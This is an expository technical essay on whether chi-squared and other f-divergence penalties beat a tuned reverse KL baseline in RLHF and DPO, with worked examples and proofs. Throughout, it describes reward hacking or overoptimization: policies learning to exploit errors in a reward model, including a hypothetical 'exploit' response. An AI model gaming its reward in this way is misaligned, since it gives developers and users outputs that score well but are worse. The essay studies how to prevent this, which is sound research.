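# Does the choice of divergence matter once a reverse KL baseline is well tuned?

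## The objective, the penalty and the question in dispute

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of which of two responses is better. It is part of post-training, the stages after a model's initial training on a large body of text that turn it from a system that continues text into one that answers questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the difference with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had no post-training, completed it with George W. Bush's name and went on with loosely related web text. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through post-training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

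The method depends on a learned score for responses, and that score is wrong in places. Developers therefore add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the model they started from. Most use the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers have proposed replacing it, partly because models trained under it still learn to exploit errors in the score. Whether a replacement helps depends a good deal on how carefully researchers tuned the KL baseline.

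### From preference pairs to a proxy reward

Preference training usually starts from a model that developers have already fine-tuned on examples of good answers. This model is the reference policy, π_ref. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, and here an action is a whole response y to a prompt x. The reference policy produces two responses to the same prompt, a person marks the better one, and the labeled pairs form the preference dataset.

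To get from pairs to a score, researchers commonly assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each response a hidden reward r(x, y) and sets the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ at

P(y₁ ≻ y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Only the difference counts, so adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt changes nothing.

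A second network, the reward model, then learns r from the data. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method, which is to add a layer that outputs a single number to a copy of the reference policy, then minimize the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the dataset, where y_w is the response the person preferred and y_l the one they rejected. The model's output is the proxy reward. It is a proxy because developers want responses that people would actually judge good, and the reward model was trained on only a finite set of such judgments, nearly all of them about responses that the reference policy was likely to write.

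### Overoptimization

Training on the proxy reward helps at first. Past some point, the proxy reward can keep rising while the responses get worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) call this overoptimization and treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. To detect it, an experimenter needs a second score, called the gold reward, to represent the true quality of the responses. Human judgments could serve as the gold reward, but collecting enough of them is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead.

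Outside language models the same failure usually goes by the name of reward hacking. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, study a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help to regulate a road full of human drivers. The real aim is short commutes. Average vehicle speed looks like a reasonable proxy, because under ordinary human driving higher speeds and shorter commutes go together. An optimizer is free to leave ordinary driving behind, and then nothing guarantees that the correlation survives. (Laidlaw and colleagues write "true reward" for gold reward and "base policy" for reference policy.)

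*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes overoptimization as a counterfactual problem. The preference data do not cover every response the policy might give, so we can't tell from them what would happen if the policy started giving the missing ones. In ordinary overfitting, by contrast, a model fits the noise in its training examples.

### The penalized objective

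The standard remedy is to maximize the proxy reward minus a charge for moving away from the reference policy:

maximize over π: E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π, π_ref),

where the expectation runs over prompts from the dataset and responses from the trained policy π, D is some divergence between the two policies, and β is the penalty strength. With β near zero the policy chases the proxy reward wherever it leads. With a very large β it barely moves.

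In the usual version, D is the reverse KL divergence, the average under the trained policy of log(π/π_ref). According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty is there to keep the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate and to preserve variety, since a policy without it may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. In practice, engineers subtract β times the log ratio from the proxy reward of each response and optimize the result with a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO).

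### Four divergences from one formula

Reverse KL is one member of a large family, the f-divergences. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, define them for this setting as

D_f(π, π_ref) = E under π_ref of f(π/π_ref),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Write u for the ratio π/π_ref, so that u = 5 means the trained policy is five times as likely as the reference policy to give that response. Choosing f fixes how much each ratio costs. If f(u) = u log u, the extra factor u turns an average under the reference policy into an average under the trained one, and the result is reverse KL.

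Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. The reference policy gives them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and training moves both to 0.5. The ratios of trained to reference probability are 0.56 and 5. Reverse KL is 0.5 · ln(0.56) + 0.5 · ln(5) = 0.51, and χ² (chi-squared) is 0.9 · (0.56 − 1)² + 0.1 · (5 − 1)² = 1.78. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for a reference policy with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, where training makes the rare response fifty times as likely.

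| Divergence | f(u) | 0.9/0.1 → 0.5/0.5 | 0.99/0.01 → 0.5/0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u log u | 0.51 | 1.61 |
| Forward KL | −log u | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Jensen-Shannon | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| χ² | (u − 1)² | 1.78 | 24.25 |

Forward KL swaps the roles of the two policies. It averages log(π_ref/π) under the reference policy and becomes infinite if training removes a response that the reference policy sometimes gives. Jensen-Shannon compares each policy with the midpoint between them and has a fixed upper limit. χ² grows with the square of π/π_ref. Between the two columns, reverse KL roughly triples, while χ² increases almost fourteenfold, nearly all of it from the one response that used to be rare. This sensitivity makes χ² appealing as a guard against overoptimization, because the reward model has the least data about responses that used to be rare.

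The table also shows that the same β can give very different penalties under different divergences. At β = 0.1, the larger shift subtracts 0.16 from the reward under reverse KL and 2.43 under χ². For small shifts, the four penalties differ only by a constant factor. When a 50/50 split moves to 51/49, both KL divergences are about 0.0002, Jensen-Shannon is about 0.0001 and χ² is about 0.0004. The choice of f can therefore matter only if training makes some responses much more or much less likely.

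Papers define these divergences with different constant factors, so their β values can't always be compared directly. Huang and colleagues put a factor of ½ in front of χ², so their β of 0.1 corresponds to 0.05 with the formula in the table. Wang and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon formula above, which gives twice the textbook value.

### Direct preference optimization

Many of the comparisons between divergences use no separate reward model at all. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, starts from the exact solution of the reverse KL objective, which is π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The awkward term Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, where only differences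 count. What remains is a loss that one can compute from the preference pairs and the two policies:

−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

Minimizing it fits the policy directly, without sampling new responses during training. The KL penalty remains implicit, and β still sets its strength. Wang and colleagues extended the method to other divergences by replacing the logarithm with f′, the derivative of f. Their derivation requires f′ to be undefined at zero. Plain χ² doesn't meet that condition, so χPO, the DPO variant that Huang and colleagues propose, penalizes a sum of χ² and reverse KL.

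### Three claims about changing the divergence

A reward–drift curve plots a model's gold reward against its drift, the measured distance from the reference policy. The points come from many copies of the model trained at different values of β, or from many checkpoints saved during a single training run. Where overoptimization occurs, the curve rises to a peak and then falls.

The *higher-curve claim* is that a better divergence raises this curve, so that a policy gets more gold reward for the same drift. In the version that matters most to a developer, the curve's peak is also higher. Huang and colleagues make the strongest form of the argument. They argue that χ² measures how far a reward model's accuracy carries over from the reference policy to a new one, which KL does not. They also construct an example in which, by their analysis, DPO cannot match χPO at any value of β, because every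 choice either overoptimizes or hardly improves on the reference policy.

The *stopping-point claim* is that the reward model and the training method fix a single curve, and a penalty decides only how far along it training goes. It comes from Gao and colleagues, who described the effect of their KL penalty on the gold reward as "akin to early stopping". They warned that the finding could be sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. They also varied the strength of only one penalty and didn't try a second divergence, so applying the claim to χ² extends it beyond what they tested. If the claim does hold for other divergences, a developer who stops a KL run at the right moment has nothing to gain from another f.

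A third possibility, which is easy to mistake for the higher-curve claim, is that a new divergence might leave the best attainable result unchanged but make a bad choice of β hurt performance less. Call this the *tolerance claim*. Suppose reverse KL scores 40, 55 and 30 at three values of β and a rival scores 53, 55 and 52. The rival does much better at two of the three values, and therefore on average, but its best score is the same. A paper that compares the methods at a single shared β, or averages over a grid, can report an advantage that disappears when each method uses its best β. Laidlaw and colleagues make both the tolerance claim and the higher-curve claim in one sentence, writing that regularizing with χ² tends to be "more robust to the choice of regularization coefficient" and often reaches a higher true reward.

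Tolerance would still be useful. Nobody observes the gold reward directly in a real training run, and Huang and colleagues concede that it is unclear how to find the ideal β for χPO from data, because it depends on quantities the developer does not know. But the tolerance claim is about how much searching is needed and the risk of a poor choice, whereas the higher-curve claim is that no amount of searching can close the gap.

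The claims imply different results once both methods are well tuned. If the rival divergence gives a higher curve, it should achieve more gold reward than KL at equal measured drift, and its highest gold reward should exceed KL's. If a penalty only picks a stopping point, points from both methods should fall on a single curve. If the rival's advantage is tolerance of a poorly chosen β, both methods should reach the same highest gold reward, but gold reward should fall more slowly on either side of the rival's best β.

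### What "well tuned" requires

Settling any of this requires a well-tuned reverse KL baseline, not a single run at a default setting. Tuning it means searching over at least the penalty strength, the learning rate and the length of training, and the rival divergence needs a search of the same size.

As the table above shows, the same β is a weak penalty under one divergence and a strong one under another, so β should be searched for each. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the policy, and a rate that suits one loss may be too high for a loss of a different shape. Training length matters because drift tends to grow as training goes on. If a run continues past its peak, the penalty will seem to have failed, even though a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from halfway through might have been good. Under the stopping-point claim, choosing the checkpoint has the same effect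 as choosing β, so comparing only final checkpoints leaves out some of what a KL baseline can do.

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tuned DPO and each of its competitors over at least six values of β and four learning rates, or at least 24 combinations per method in each setting. They also plotted quality against KL divergence from a reference model. Huang and colleagues tried far fewer settings in their main experiments. They used two values of β, three training lengths and one learning rate for both methods, and compared the final checkpoint of each run. They shared the learning rate to be fair, which treats the two methods alike but doesn't show that the rate was a good one for either.

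Checkpoints and settings also have to be chosen on prompts held out from training, and the final score should come from a third set, untouched until the end. Picking the best of 24 noisy results and reporting that same score overstates the winner's performance. The overstatement grows with the number of runs, which unfairly favors a method that got a longer search. Selection should use the gold reward or the nearest available substitute, such as the verdict of a separate judge, rather than the proxy reward, which under overoptimization keeps rising after the responses have begun to get worse.

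## How the divergence shapes the optimal policy

For a single prompt and a fixed reward model, the penalized objective has an exact solution, which is the policy that perfect training would produce regardless of learning rate or stopping time. Under every f-divergence, this policy gives each response its reference probability times a factor that rises with its proxy reward. The divergence determines how steeply the factor rises.

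### The general solution

As before, write u(y) for the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). On one prompt the objective is the average, under the reference policy, of u·r − β f(u). The ratio must itself average 1, because the probabilities π(y) have to sum to one, and a Lagrange multiplier λ enforces this condition. Setting the derivative with respect to each u(y) to zero gives r(y) − λ = β f′(u(y)), and therefore

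π*(y) = π_ref(y) · (f′)⁻¹((r(y) − λ)/β).

Here f′(u) is the rate at which the penalty grows as the ratio rises, and λ is a threshold shared by all responses to the prompt. The optimal policy raises each ratio until β times f′(u) equals the response's reward minus λ. If the reward is too low for any positive ratio to satisfy the equation, the response gets probability zero. As Wu and colleagues point out, adding the same constant to every reward leaves the policy unchanged, because λ rises by the same amount.

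Some papers print a different formula, which divides by a normalizing constant Z(x) instead of subtracting λ. Wang and colleagues start from it before moving to the subtracted form, and *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) repeats it. The formula is correct only for reverse KL, because an exponential turns subtraction into division. For χ², suppose two responses are equally likely and have rewards 0 and 1, with f(u) = ½(u − 1)² and β = 1. The correct probabilities are 0.25 and 0.75, but dividing gives 0.33 and 0.67. If both rewards rise by 10, dividing gives 0.48 and 0.52, although the increase should make no difference. The DPO variants of Wang and colleagues use the subtracted form, so the error doesn't affect them.

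### Exponential and linear factors

The table applies the general formula to four penalties, for rewards between 0 and R_max. It uses the factor of ½ that Huang and colleagues put in front of χ².

| Penalty | f′(u) | Ratio u for a response with reward r | Cap on the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | log u + 1 | exp(r/β)/Z | exp(R_max/β) |
| χ² | u − 1 | max(0, 1 + (r − λ)/β) | 1 + R_max/β |
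| χ² plus reverse KL | u + log u | W(exp((r − λ)/β)) | 1 + R_max/β |
| Forward KL | −1/u | β/(λ − r) | none if β ≤ R_max |

Each extra unit of reward multiplies the ratio by e^(1/β) under reverse KL, but adds 1/β to it under χ². The χ² formula also sets the ratio to zero for responses whose reward falls too far below the threshold. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) and *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) give the same χ² solution, with the 1 absorbed into λ. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) extends it to a family in which the ratio grows as the power 1/(α − 1) of a linear function of reward. Setting α = 2 gives χ², and letting α fall towards 1 gives reverse KL.

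Plain χ² doesn't fit into DPO because of the cutoff, since DPO has to recover rewards from probability ratios. If several responses with different low rewards all have a ratio of zero, we can't tell from the ratios which rewards were lower. Adding reverse KL fixes this because the slope of u log u goes to minus infinity as u approaches zero, so no response loses all its probability.

The mixture's solution uses the Lambert function W, where W(y) is the number w that satisfies w·e^w = y. Huang and colleagues show that the factor W(e^z) lies between z/2 and z for z ≥ 1, and stays within a constant factor of e^z for z ≤ 1. The χPO policy therefore behaves like the χ² policy for high-scoring responses and like the reverse KL policy for low-scoring ones.

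For reverse KL, Z is an average of exponentials of non-negative numbers, so it is at least 1 and the ratio can't exceed exp(R_max/β). For χ², averaging the formula over the reference policy shows that λ is at least the mean reward, which is non-negative, so the ratio can't exceed 1 + R_max/β. For the mixture, some response must have a ratio u ≤ 1, because the ratios average 1. That response has u + log u ≤ 1, so λ is at least −β. Every response therefore satisfies u + log u ≤ 1 + R_max/β. When u > 1, log u is positive, so u is also below 1 + R_max/β.

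With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, the cap is 11 under χ² and about 22,000 under reverse KL. Halving β raises the χ² cap to 21 and squares the reverse KL cap, to about 485 million. These figures show how differently the two penalties behave when β is small. They don't show that χ² is safer, because they compare the penalties at equal β rather than equal drift.

The cap also limits how many draws rejection sampling needs. Huang, Block and colleagues use this method, drawing responses from the reference policy and accepting each with a probability proportional to its ratio. The number of draws grows with the largest ratio, which scales with R_max/β under χ² but can be exponential in R_max/β under reverse KL.

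A kind of response that makes up a fraction p of the reference policy's output can't have a ratio above 1/p under any penalty. A cap of 11 can therefore restrict only behavior that the reference policy produces less than one time in eleven. When β is large, all the ratios stay near 1, and *f-Divergence constrained policy improvement* (2018) shows that every f-divergence then gives the linear χ² solution.

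### Proxy reward at a fixed KL

No policy with the same KL from the reference policy has a higher proxy reward than the exponential policy π_β. This is because π_β maximizes E[r] − β KL, and a policy with the same KL and a higher proxy reward would score higher on that objective.

A short calculation gives the size of the gap. Since log(π_β/π_ref) = r/β − log Z, the definition of KL gives, for any policy π,

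E_π[r] = β log Z + β KL(π, π_ref) − β KL(π, π_β).

The last term is zero for π_β and negative for every other policy. Another policy π with the same KL from the reference policy as π_β therefore has an expected reward exactly β KL(π, π_β) lower. The result also holds on average over a set of prompts if every prompt uses the same β.

A χ² policy therefore can't beat reverse KL on proxy reward at equal KL. If it has more gold reward at that KL, the gain has to come from errors in the proxy. By the same argument, the χ² solution has the highest proxy reward at a fixed χ², so the choice of drift measure favors one side, and any plot against KL favors reverse KL.

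### Two-valued rewards

Many training tasks use only two reward values, such as 1 for a correct answer to a math problem and 0 for a wrong one. On a single prompt in such a task, every smooth, strictly convex f produces the same set of policies.

For one prompt with a pass-or-fail reward, the stopping-point claim is a theorem. The optimal ratio depends on a response only through its reward, so all the correct answers share one ratio and all the wrong answers share another. If p is the reference policy's chance of a correct answer and q is the trained policy's, the two ratios must be q/p and (1 − q)/(1 − p), so q alone fixes the whole policy. As β falls, q rises continuously from p towards 1 whichever divergence is in use. The divergence only changes which β gives which q. Policies with the same q are identical, so they have the same gold reward even if the grader is wrong about some answers.

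Reverse KL and χ² lead to different policies when several prompts share one β. Reverse KL multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β) on every prompt, while χ² adds p(1 − p)/β to the reference policy's probability of success p, up to a maximum of 1. For example, if the reference policy gets an easy prompt right half the time and a hard one right 1% of the time, a reverse KL policy that reaches 95% on the easy prompt reaches 16% on the hard one, for a total KL of 0.80 nats. At the same total KL, the χ² policy reaches 100% on the easy prompt and 8.5% on the hard one.

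If the grader is accurate, reverse KL does slightly better in this example, with an average success rate of 55.6% against 54.3%. If the grader mostly passes wrong answers on hard prompts, putting less of the drift on those prompts could help. In either case, the divergence controls how the drift is distributed across prompts.

### An example with three kinds of response

With three reward levels, the choice of divergence matters even on a single prompt. Suppose the reference policy gives a dull answer 90% of the time, a good answer 9.9% of the time, and an answer that exploits a flaw in the reward model 0.1% of the time. These answers have proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and gold rewards of 0, 1 and −5. The reference policy's average gold reward is 0.099 − 0.005 = 0.094.

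Reverse KL at β = 0.5 gives the three answers weights of 0.9, 0.099·e² and 0.001·e⁴, or 0.900, 0.732 and 0.055. Dividing by their sum, 1.686, gives probabilities of 0.534, 0.434 and 0.032. The policy's KL from the reference is 0.47 nats, and its gold reward is 0.434 − 5 · 0.032 = 0.27. For χ², the ratios of policy to reference probability are 1 + (r − 0.101)/β as long as all three are positive, where r is the proxy reward and 0.101 is its mean under the reference policy. At β = 0.2375 the ratios are 0.575, 4.785 and 8.996, which gives the same KL and a gold reward of 0.43.

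The table adds the other two penalties at that KL, along with the highest gold reward that each can reach at any β.

| Penalty | Dull / good / exploit at 0.47 nats | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Best gold reward at any β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.534 / 0.434 / 0.032 | 0.499 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| χ² | 0.517 / 0.474 / 0.009 | 0.492 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| χ² plus reverse KL | 0.518 / 0.472 / 0.010 | 0.493 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
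| Forward KL | 0.725 / 0.158 / 0.117 | 0.392 | −0.43 | 0.13 |

Tuning β doesn't solve the problem with reverse KL here. To make good answers common, the policy has to raise their probability relative to dull ones by a large factor, e^(1/β). The exploit scores one point more than a good answer, just as a good answer scores one point more than a dull one, so the same factor raises the exploit's probability relative to the good answer. The best compromise is at β = 0.52, where the factor is about 6.8.

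Under χ², the exploit's ratio stays at most about twice the good answer's until the dull answer has disappeared. The dull answer disappears at β = 0.101, where the policy gives good answers 98% of the time and the exploit 2% of the time, for a gold reward of 0.88. A reverse KL policy at the same distance from the reference, 2.3 nats, gives the exploit 26% of the time and has a gold reward of −0.70.

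χ² doesn't remove overoptimization, though. Its gold reward turns negative once β drops below about 0.006, and at 0.001 the policy produces nothing but the exploit. Still, any β from 0.01 to 0.44 beats the best that reverse KL can do, so both the higher-curve claim and the tolerance claim hold in this example. Forward KL does worse than reverse KL because its penalty grows even more slowly for large ratios. What helps is a steeper penalty on large ratios, and simply moving away from reverse KL can make things worse.

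If the reward model had instead been right about the rare answer, its gold reward would be 2 rather than −5. Gold and proxy rewards would then be equal, so by the result above, reverse KL must do at least as well as χ² at any given KL. At 0.47 nats, χ² scores only about 0.01 lower. The gap grows as the policy drifts further, and at 2.3 nats χ² scores 1.02 and reverse KL scores 1.13.

The outcome also depends on which answer the reward model misjudges. If the rare answer's gold reward stays at 2 but the middle answer's is −1, then at 0.47 nats reverse KL has a gold reward of −0.37 and χ² has −0.46, because χ² puts slightly more probability on the middle answer. So the divergence matters when the reward model's errors are concentrated in rare, high-scoring responses, but a steeper penalty on large ratios offers no protection against errors in responses that the reference policy gives fairly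 often.

### When the reward has a heavy tail

The proxy reward in the three-response example can't exceed 2. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) covers rewards with no upper limit. It defines the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the gold reward and X is the reward model's error, and considers how often extreme values occur under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. Power laws and lognormal distributions are heavy-tailed, unlike normal and exponential distributions.

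Their theorem assumes that the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite mean. Then for any target M, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy stays within the budget and has an average proxy reward above M. The theorem assumes nothing about how the error relates to the gold reward. It applies to language models because they build a response by appending tokens, and the reward depends only on the finished text.

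The proof constructs the policy by choosing a high threshold t and raising the total probability of all responses that score above it to c/t, keeping their relative probabilities the same. This adds at least about c to the average reward. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which the probability rose. In a heavy tail, scores above t are common enough that this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence goes to zero as t rises.

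Suppose the chance of a score above x is 1/x³. Raising the probability of scores above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds about 15 to the average and requires a reverse KL of 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of scores above one million to one in 100,000 also adds about 15, but requires only 0.0003 nats. If the chance of a score above x is instead e^(−x), which is not a heavy tail, raising either probability to the same level adds about 10 to the average and requires about 10 nats.

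A companion theorem shows that if a quantity is light-tailed under the reference policy, the change in its average goes to zero as the KL does. So if the gold reward is light-tailed but errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL from the reference policy and almost no gain in gold reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The exponential solution also fails to exist in this case, because its normalizing constant Z, the average of exp(r/β), is infinite for every β, and the penalized objective therefore has no maximum.

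The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the training dynamics and that a bounded reward prevents the problem. They think gold reward will probably end up near zero when developers cap the KL or adjust β to hold it at a target, but they don't prove this.

They also leave open whether another penalty would work. Whether χ² would work depends on the variance of the proxy reward. In the power-law example, χ² (without the factor of ½) is about 100,000 at the lower threshold and 100 million at the higher one, while KL shrinks towards zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy's gain in average proxy reward is at most the square root of the product of χ² and the variance of that reward under the reference policy. If the variance is finite, χ² therefore limits the gain even when the tail is heavy.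 If the variance is infinite, as when the chance of a score above x falls like 1/x^1.5, a χ² penalty also fails under the same construction.

By contrast, Kwa and colleagues show that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the gold reward, the gold reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as β goes to zero, as long as the gold reward itself has no upper bound. For example, suppose the gold reward V and the error X are independent and normal, with standard deviations of 2 and 1. The exponential factor then raises the mean of V by 4/β and the mean of X by 1/β. At any β, four-fifths of the gain in proxy reward is a gain in gold reward, so there is no overoptimization.

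To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on the Pythia language model. Each scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked approximately normal, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

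Because random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. A policy that produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from Llama's usual behavior and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and the results come from two fairly small models, so they don't rule out heavy tails in other reward models.

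The failure does occur when experimenters add a heavy tail to the reward. Kwa and colleagues used PPO to train a 1-billion-parameter model on a learned reward plus an artificial heavy-tailed bonus based on how many times the word "the" appeared. They adjusted the KL penalty during training to keep KL near 0.5. The proxy reward passed one billion, and the responses filled with "the". Kwa and colleagues note that clipping the reward would have prevented this.

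If real reward models are light-tailed, heavy tails can't explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the independence assumption fails instead, because responses with large errors tend to be bad in other ways. In their example, both parts of the reward are light-tailed and the error averages zero at every level of quality, but large errors occur only in responses of middling quality. Selecting for ever higher proxy reward then brings the average gold reward back to its starting point. The three-response example fails for a related reason. Its rewards are bounded, but only the highest-scoring answer has an error.

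## Coverage-based guarantees and how far they reach

The three-response example took the reward model's error as given. In practice, much of that error comes from limited preference data, and it tends to be largest for responses that rarely appear in the preference pairs. We can use learning theory to work out how many pairs a method needs before its policy is close to a good one. That number depends on how well the data cover the policies involved, and χ² matters here because it is, apart from a constant, a standard measure of coverage.

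### One well-covered policy or all policies

Suppose the reference policy wrote both responses in every preference pair. The coverage coefficient of a policy π is the average, under π, of its probability ratio to the reference policy:

C(π) = E under π of π/π_ref = 1 + χ²(π, π_ref),

with χ² as in the first table, without the factor of ½. The reference policy has a coefficient of 1, the lowest possible. A policy that always gives a response the reference policy gives one time in a hundred has a coefficient of 100, and only about 1% of the responses in the data bear on it directly.

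The theory compares the trained policy π̂ with a comparator μ, which can be any policy we want to match. The regret is J(μ) − J(π̂), where J is a policy's average gold reward. Here the gold reward is whatever reward function generated the preference labels.

Under a single-policy guarantee, the number of pairs needed to match μ grows with C(μ) alone, while under an all-policy guarantee it grows with the largest coefficient of any policy the model could represent. Suppose the reference policy gives a decent summary half the time and some odd response one time in a million. A policy that always gives the decent summary has a coefficient of 2, so a method with a single-policy guarantee needs little data to match it. A policy that always gives the odd response has a coefficient of a million, and the all-policy guarantee has to account for it because an overestimated reward for that response could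 pull the trained policy towards it. Huang and colleagues therefore treat a single-policy guarantee as a certificate of robustness to overoptimization. The reference policy is one of the comparators, so with enough data the trained policy can't end up much worse than the reference policy.

The usual way to get such a guarantee is pessimism, which means lowering each estimated reward by its uncertainty. When the set of possible responses is small, one can gauge that uncertainty by counting how often each response appears in the data. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) subtracts an amount proportional to one over the square root of that count, and estimates a reward of zero for any response that never appears. Counting doesn't work for language models, because they seldom write the same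 long response twice. χPO instead gets the effect of pessimism from a penalty that an ordinary training run can compute.

### The χPO loss and its theorem

DPO compares the log ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. χPO replaces log u with φ(u) = u + log u, which gives the loss

−log σ( clip[ βφ(u_w) − βφ(u_l) ] ),

where u_w and u_l are the ratios π/π_ref for the preferred and the rejected response. Gold rewards lie between 0 and R, and the clip keeps the difference between −2R and 2R.

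With the extra u, a large lead in implicit reward requires a far smaller ratio than under DPO. The extra u also lowers the cap on the optimal policy's ratios.

The theorem that Huang and colleagues prove holds with probability at least 1 − δ and for every comparator μ at once. Leaving out constant factors, it limits the regret to

V e^(2R) √(C(μ) L / n) + β C(μ) + V² e^(4R) L / (β n).

n is the number of preference pairs, V is an upper limit on differences in implicit reward, and L = log(|Π|/δ), where |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent. With the best β for a given μ, the bound is of the same order as its first term, so the number of pairs needed to come within ε of the comparator is proportional to C(μ)/ε². The known guarantees for DPO replace C(μ) with the largest coefficient of any policy.

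### How the penalty cancels the error

The proof begins with the implicit reward of the trained policy, r̂ = βφ(u). Minimizing the χPO loss fits a Bradley-Terry reward model whose rewards have this form, so standard results for such fits apply. Let ε² be the mean squared error in the reward difference that r̂ assigns to two responses drawn from the reference policy. This error is at most of order R² e^(4R) L/n. The exponential factor arises because the win probability flattens as the reward difference grows. A response whose reward is higher by 5 wins 99.3% of comparisons and one whose reward is higher by 6 wins 99.8%, so telling these differences apart takes a lot of data.

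That result covers only responses the reference policy tends to write. To extend it to another policy π, write e for the error on a response. The average of |e| under π equals the average of u·|e| under the reference policy, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_π|e| ≤ √(E_ref[u²]) · √(E_ref[e²]) = √C(π) · ε.

An error of 0.01 on the data can grow to at most 0.1 under a policy with a coefficient of 100, and to at most 1 under one with a coefficient of 10,000. These figures leave out an extra factor of about 2V/R in the full proof, which comes from the clipping.

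Limiting KL gives much weaker protection than limiting χ². Suppose the reward model is wrong by 1 on a single response that the reference policy gives once in a million times, and right about everything else. Then ε is 0.001. A policy with a KL of 1 nat from the reference could give that response 9.5% of the time, for an average error of 0.095. If the response were a million times rarer, ε would drop to 0.000001, but a policy at 1 nat could still give it 4.3% of the time. Limiting χ² to 1 keeps the average error to about ε in both cases.

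The next step uses the fact that π̂ maximizes r̂ minus β times the mixed penalty. No comparator scores higher on that objective, so the regret is at most the sum of two errors. One is the amount by which the objective undervalues μ, which is at most ε√C(μ) plus the penalty on μ, itself no more than 1.5β(C(μ) − 1). The other is the amount by which the objective overvalues π̂, which is at most

ε√C(π̂) − (β/2)(C(π̂) − 1).

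Without the subtracted penalty, this second error would be limited only by the trained policy's coefficient, C(π̂), which is how all-policy guarantees arise. The penalty is linear in C, so it eventually outgrows the square root in the error. The difference ε√C − βC/2 never exceeds ε²/(2β), so C(π̂) drops out of the bound. The same argument fails for a pure KL penalty because KL is at most log C, which grows more slowly than √C.

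Choosing β still involves a trade-off between bias and overoptimization. The bias, which is the improvement that the penalty prevents, is of order βC(μ), and the overoptimization error is of order ε²/β. With ε = 0.01 and C(μ) = 100, setting β = 0.001 makes both 0.1. Multiplying β by ten raises the bias to 1, and dividing it by ten raises the overoptimization error to 1.

### A case in which no β rescues DPO

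Huang and colleagues construct a problem with two equally common prompts in which DPO fails, because an upper bound that fails for DPO doesn't prove that DPO itself fails.

On the risky prompt, the reference policy gives a safe response, worth ½, with probability ½. Two other responses each have probability 1/(2n), and one is worth 1 and the other 0. All remaining responses are worth 0. In more than a tenth of datasets, neither rare response appears. The learner chooses between two reward functions that differ in which rare response is worth 1, so both fit such a dataset equally well. The construction then assumes that the learner picks the wrong one.

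DPO multiplies the odds of the worthless response against the safe one by e^(1/(2β)). Those odds start at 1/n, so for any β below 1/(2 ln n) the worthless response becomes more common than the safe one. A larger β avoids this but increases regret on the low-stakes prompt, where the safe response has a reward of only ln 2/(2 ln n) and all others have zero. With β at or above 1/(2 ln n), DPO gives the safe response on that prompt at most two-thirds of the time, and its average regret is at least ln 2/(16 ln n). Even with the best β, DPO's regret is therefore of order 1/log n. χPO can use a β of order 1/√n without making the worthless response common, and its regret is at most of order 1/√n.

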